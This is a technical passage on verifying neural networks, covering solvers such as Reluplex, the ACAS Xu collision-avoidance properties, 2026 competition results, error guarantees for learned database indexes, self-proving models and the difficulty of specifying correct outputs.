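*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could check networks of this size, about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. The solver represents a network as linear equations and, for each unit, the condition that its output equals max(0, input). It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programming. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), it lets units violate this condition temporarily, then repairs the violations. It considers a unit's two states separately only if the repairs do not fix the violation. *DeepSafe*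 (2017) notes that the solver can often ignore many of these conditions, even though they cause most of the difficulty.

A typical property is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The standard test has ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 checks. In the original work, checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds per check, and three tools decided all 186, proving that the property holds in 139 cases and finding a violation in the other 47.

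Each of the 139 proofs covers every combination of inputs to which the property applies, including those never tested in simulation. For each violation, engineers get a specific input and can judge whether it could occur in flight. But the ten properties do not define the right advisory in every situation, so a network could satisfy them all and still give bad advice elsewhere. The properties also concern single advisories, whereas avoiding a collision takes a sequence of them and depends on how both aircraft respond.

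### How far verification has come

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 checks, on networks ranging from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. The best tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 properties and refuting 1,182. The table shows its results on four of the 24 sets of problems.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs covered by a check | Decided |
|---|---|---|---|
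| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | a region of the five-dimensional input space | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | every state within fixed limits | 12 of 12 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | mostly changes to given sensor readings | 62 of 62 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | small changes to one given image | 160 of 200 |

The overall figure of 94% is weak evidence about large networks, because nearly a third of the checks concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. Individual results can also understate the tool's ability. The organisers of the CIFAR-100 set, for example, left out the images that were easiest to verify. α,β-CROWN decided 38 of the 60 problems in the hardest set of image classifiers, but the set's designer had chosen mostly problems that the tool had taken a long time to solve or had failed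 to solve.

For large networks, the checks usually cover only a small neighbourhood of one input. The network with 138 million parameters classifies photographs, and its 18 checks test whether limited changes to the pixels of a given photograph can change the label. Proofs for many inputs can be combined to bound an average error. One classifier of small photographs in the competition had an ordinary accuracy of 83.5%. For 66.0% of 10,000 test images, α,β-CROWN proved that the label is correct and remains correct if each pixel value changes by up to 2/255 of its range. The adversarial risk on the 10,000 images is therefore at most 34%. Each proof is a worst-case guarantee for one neighbourhood, so a new photograph needs its own check.

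Verification tools can contain errors themselves. In 2026, the fourth-place tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The second-place tool, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had built it in two months with an AI coding agent. Many tools also analyze the network using exact real numbers, but computers run it with rounded ones, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in theory may fail in practice. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, that tools output proofs that a separate program could check.

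### Learned database indexes

If a system only has to handle a finite list of known inputs, measuring the error on each one can replace these proofs. A database index, for example, finds the position of a key, such as a customer number, in a sorted list. Binary search does this by repeatedly halving the list, which takes up to 27 comparisons for 100 million keys. A learned index uses a model to predict the position and then searches nearby.

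The developer can run the model on every stored key and record the largest error E. A search that covers E positions on either side of the prediction is then certain to find any stored key. If E is 500, the window contains 1,001 positions, and binary search needs 10 comparisons. But if the model misplaces a single key by a million positions, the window grows to about two million positions and every search needs 21 comparisons, however small the average error is.

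The search can avoid this extra work by starting at the prediction and doubling its range until it encloses the key. Then only the badly predicted key takes long to find. The average error determines the typical speed, and no model error can make the result wrong.

Users may also search for keys that are not in the list. If the model's predictions never decrease as the key increases, the prediction for a missing key lies between those for its two neighbours, and a window one position wider is enough. For a network without this property, a verification tool can check whether the predictions for each interval of keys stay within a permitted range of positions. The competition included learned indexes with specifications of this kind.

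Zeighami and Shahabi (2024), in *Towards Establishing Guaranteed Error for Learned Database Operations*, calculate how large a model must be to guarantee a largest error of ε. Suppose a list has n keys, each with one of u possible values. To guarantee this for every such list, the model needs at least

n/(2ε + 1) · log₂(1 + (2ε + 1)·u/n)

bits, for any ε from 1 up to n/2. The model may have different weights for each list, but with fewer bits there are too few possible models to serve all lists.

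For a million keys with 2^32 possible values and ε = 100, the bound is about 98,000 bits, or 12 kilobytes. For ε = 10, it is eight times as large. A plain table of every 201st key guarantees an error of at most 100 with about 159,000 bits, so a learned model saves less than 40% of the space on the hardest lists. Learned indexes save more when the keys follow a pattern, such as even spacing, where two numbers describe the whole list.

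If keys can be real numbers of unlimited precision, no finite model can guarantee a largest error below n/2. When all n keys lie extremely close to one point, the correct position jumps from 0 to n there. A model that places the jump slightly wrong is off by n for queries between the true jump and the predicted one. These queries are so rare that they hardly affect the average. Zeighami and Shahabi prove that about 1.5 million bits are enough to guarantee an average error of 100 for any million real-valued keys when queries are uniformly distributed.

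### Checking each answer

The local search in a learned index corrects the model's answer at every lookup. For many other tasks, a program can at least check whether an answer is correct. The user can then rely on every answer that passes, even if nobody has verified the model.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of models that prove to a verifier that their answers are correct. After giving an answer for an input, the model acts as a prover and tries to convince the verifier by responding to its questions. The verifier is an efficient program that people have written and analysed, and it must meet two conditions for every input. Some prover can always convince it of the correct answer, and no prover can convince it of a wrong answer with probability above a small number s. The second condition, soundness, holds even against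 provers that have unlimited computing power and know how the verifier works.

A model is β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answer with probability at least β on a random input. Its answers are then correct with probability at least β − s. Although β is an average over inputs, soundness holds on every input, so the verifier accepts any wrong answer with probability at most s. A model with β = 0.6 is therefore safe to use where a wrong answer would be harmful, as long as the user can do without an answer in up to 40% of cases.

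Amit and colleagues trained a transformer to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove the result. For 1001 and 357, the answer is 7, and a short proof is the equation

7 = 5 × 1001 − 14 × 357.

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 7 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 1001 and 357 also divides the right-hand side, so it divides 7 and cannot be larger than 7. A wrong answer has no such proof, so s is zero here. For example, the answer 14 would be rejected because it does not divide 1001, and the answer 1 would be rejected because the right-hand side is always a multiple of 7.

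Proof checkers such as Lean work similarly, with a complete formal proof in place of the equation. If the formal statement expresses the intended question, Lean's check of the Navier–Stokes proof is therefore convincing no matter how often the AI agents failed before they found the proof.

An answer the verifier rejects may be wrong, or it may be correct with a faulty proof. Amit and colleagues suggest asking the model again or finding a better model. Whether asking again helps depends on why the model fails. If each attempt on each input has an independent 60% chance of passing, all ten of ten attempts fail on only about one input in 10,000. If the model always fails on the same 40% of inputs, more attempts on those inputs won't help. When s is above zero, repetition also gives the verifier more chances to accept a wrong answer. If s is one in a million, the probability of accepting a wrong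 answer at least once in a thousand attempts could be up to 0.1%.

When no answer passes, the user needs a fallback, such as a slower conventional algorithm, a person, or leaving the question open. For greatest common divisors, the fallback can be Euclid's algorithm, which always works. An open mathematical problem can stay open. A collision-avoidance system has to issue an advisory within seconds, so it needs either a network that engineers have verified in advance or a simple manoeuvre that is safe whenever the check fails. An attacker who knows which inputs make the model fail can still block the service, but cannot make it give wrong answers more often than s allows.

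### A trained component that is correct at every size

Verification of a whole model normally covers inputs of a fixed size. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (November 2026), Mohsenvand proved small trained networks correct for inputs of every size. Each network works beside an unmodified language model, which reads sentences such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker". The network, which Mohsenvand calls a block, combines them to decide whether one person is an ancestor of another. The block learned from yes-or-no answers about texts with at most 16 statements.

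The block stores three bits for every pair of mentions of people. In each round it looks for a third mention that links the pair, and may switch bits on but never off. The trained weights affect only which combinations of bits switch on other bits, so a finite table describes the block's behaviour completely. Two calculations on this table determine whether the block is correct.

We can rule out a false "yes" by running the block on one small template. If Tom is not a descendant of Maria, we can sort everyone in the text into two groups, Maria's descendants and all others, with Tom among the others. Replacing each person with their group turns a text of any length into this template. Whenever the block switches on a bit for two people, it also switches on that bit for their groups. If this holds in one round, it holds in the next. So if the block outputs "no" on the template, it outputs "no"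 on every text in which Tom is not a descendant of Maria.

The other calculation rules out a false "no" by checking that the block can join two shorter chains of parents and children into a longer one. If it can, the longest chain it recognises doubles in length each round, so a chain of 1,000 statements needs about ten rounds, plus a fixed number of extra ones.

Of 28 training runs, 23 learned the task, and the calculations proved all 23 correct at every size. Lean also checked the proofs for nine of them. The calculations rejected the other five runs. One of these had found a rule that extends chains step by step instead of doubling them. It answered all 3,000 random test texts correctly when given as many rounds as it needed, but it failed on chains of four statements within the permitted number of rounds. The theorems on exact learning show that training is not guaranteed to find an exact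 rule, but the check can identify the runs that did.

The proofs assume that the block's input matches names correctly, that each statement and each question names two different people, and that nobody is their own ancestor. They don't cover how well the language model reads the sentences, which has to be measured. The larger of the two models in this test read 24,190 of 24,192 sentences correctly. When the block used each reading separately, the two mistakes reduced its accuracy to 98.96% on texts with 1,000 statements. The block made no errors when it took a majority vote over all sentences with the same wording, but that works only because the sentences follow a few fixed patterns.

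The importance of reading the text correctly is clearer on CLUTRR, a collection of family stories written by many different people. When Mohsenvand supplied the family relations directly, a block of the same kind answered 1,039 of 1,048 questions correctly. When the block relied on a language model to read the stories, the best version reached about 65%, and the proofs do not cover that version.

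### Writing down what a correct output is

All these methods require a precise statement of what counts as a correct output. That statement is short for the valve, the database and the greatest common divisor. But for a network that has to recognise pedestrians, nobody can write a formula for identifying which arrays of pixel values show a pedestrian, and such a formula might make the network unnecessary.

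Researchers who verify image classifiers therefore check instead that the label stays the same when a given image changes slightly. A classifier that labels every image "no pedestrian" is useless, but it passes this check on every photograph of an empty street. The check also has to start from images that people have labelled, so it gives no guarantee about a new scene.

Another substitute is a second network that generates images. In one set of problems in the competition, a network steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. An image generator placed in front of it turns the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for the surroundings into a picture. A verification tool then has to handle only these four inputs instead of every pixel. The resulting proof covers every picture the generator can produce, but these may not include anything that looks like a real runway in heavy rain.

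The sentence classifiers in the competition have the same limitation. One has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Its designers collected several phrasings of each question, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing each group. A proof covers every point in the box, but an unusual phrasing can fall outside it, and a sentence with a different meaning might fall inside.

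People may disagree about whether an open-ended answer is correct. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) studies how a developer can prove a model's average score to an auditor who evaluates far fewer outputs. The method allows the two parties to judge some outputs differently, as often happens with questions of safety or ethics. If they disagree completely on 3% of outputs, the method is guaranteed to expose a false claim only when the claimed score is wrong by more than six percentage points. The proof also covers only the average score and does not certify any single output.

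Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, consider tasks that are impractical to specify formally, such as checking whether a program matches a description in ordinary language. They train the verifier too, using examples with known answers. Ideally, they would minimise its largest error over all inputs, so that it would rarely accept any given wrong program, but they can calculate this error only on the examples they have. A trained verifier may catch many mistakes that a person would miss. But it learns soundness from samples, so without a proof, it could still make rare errors on new inputs, as could the model it checks.
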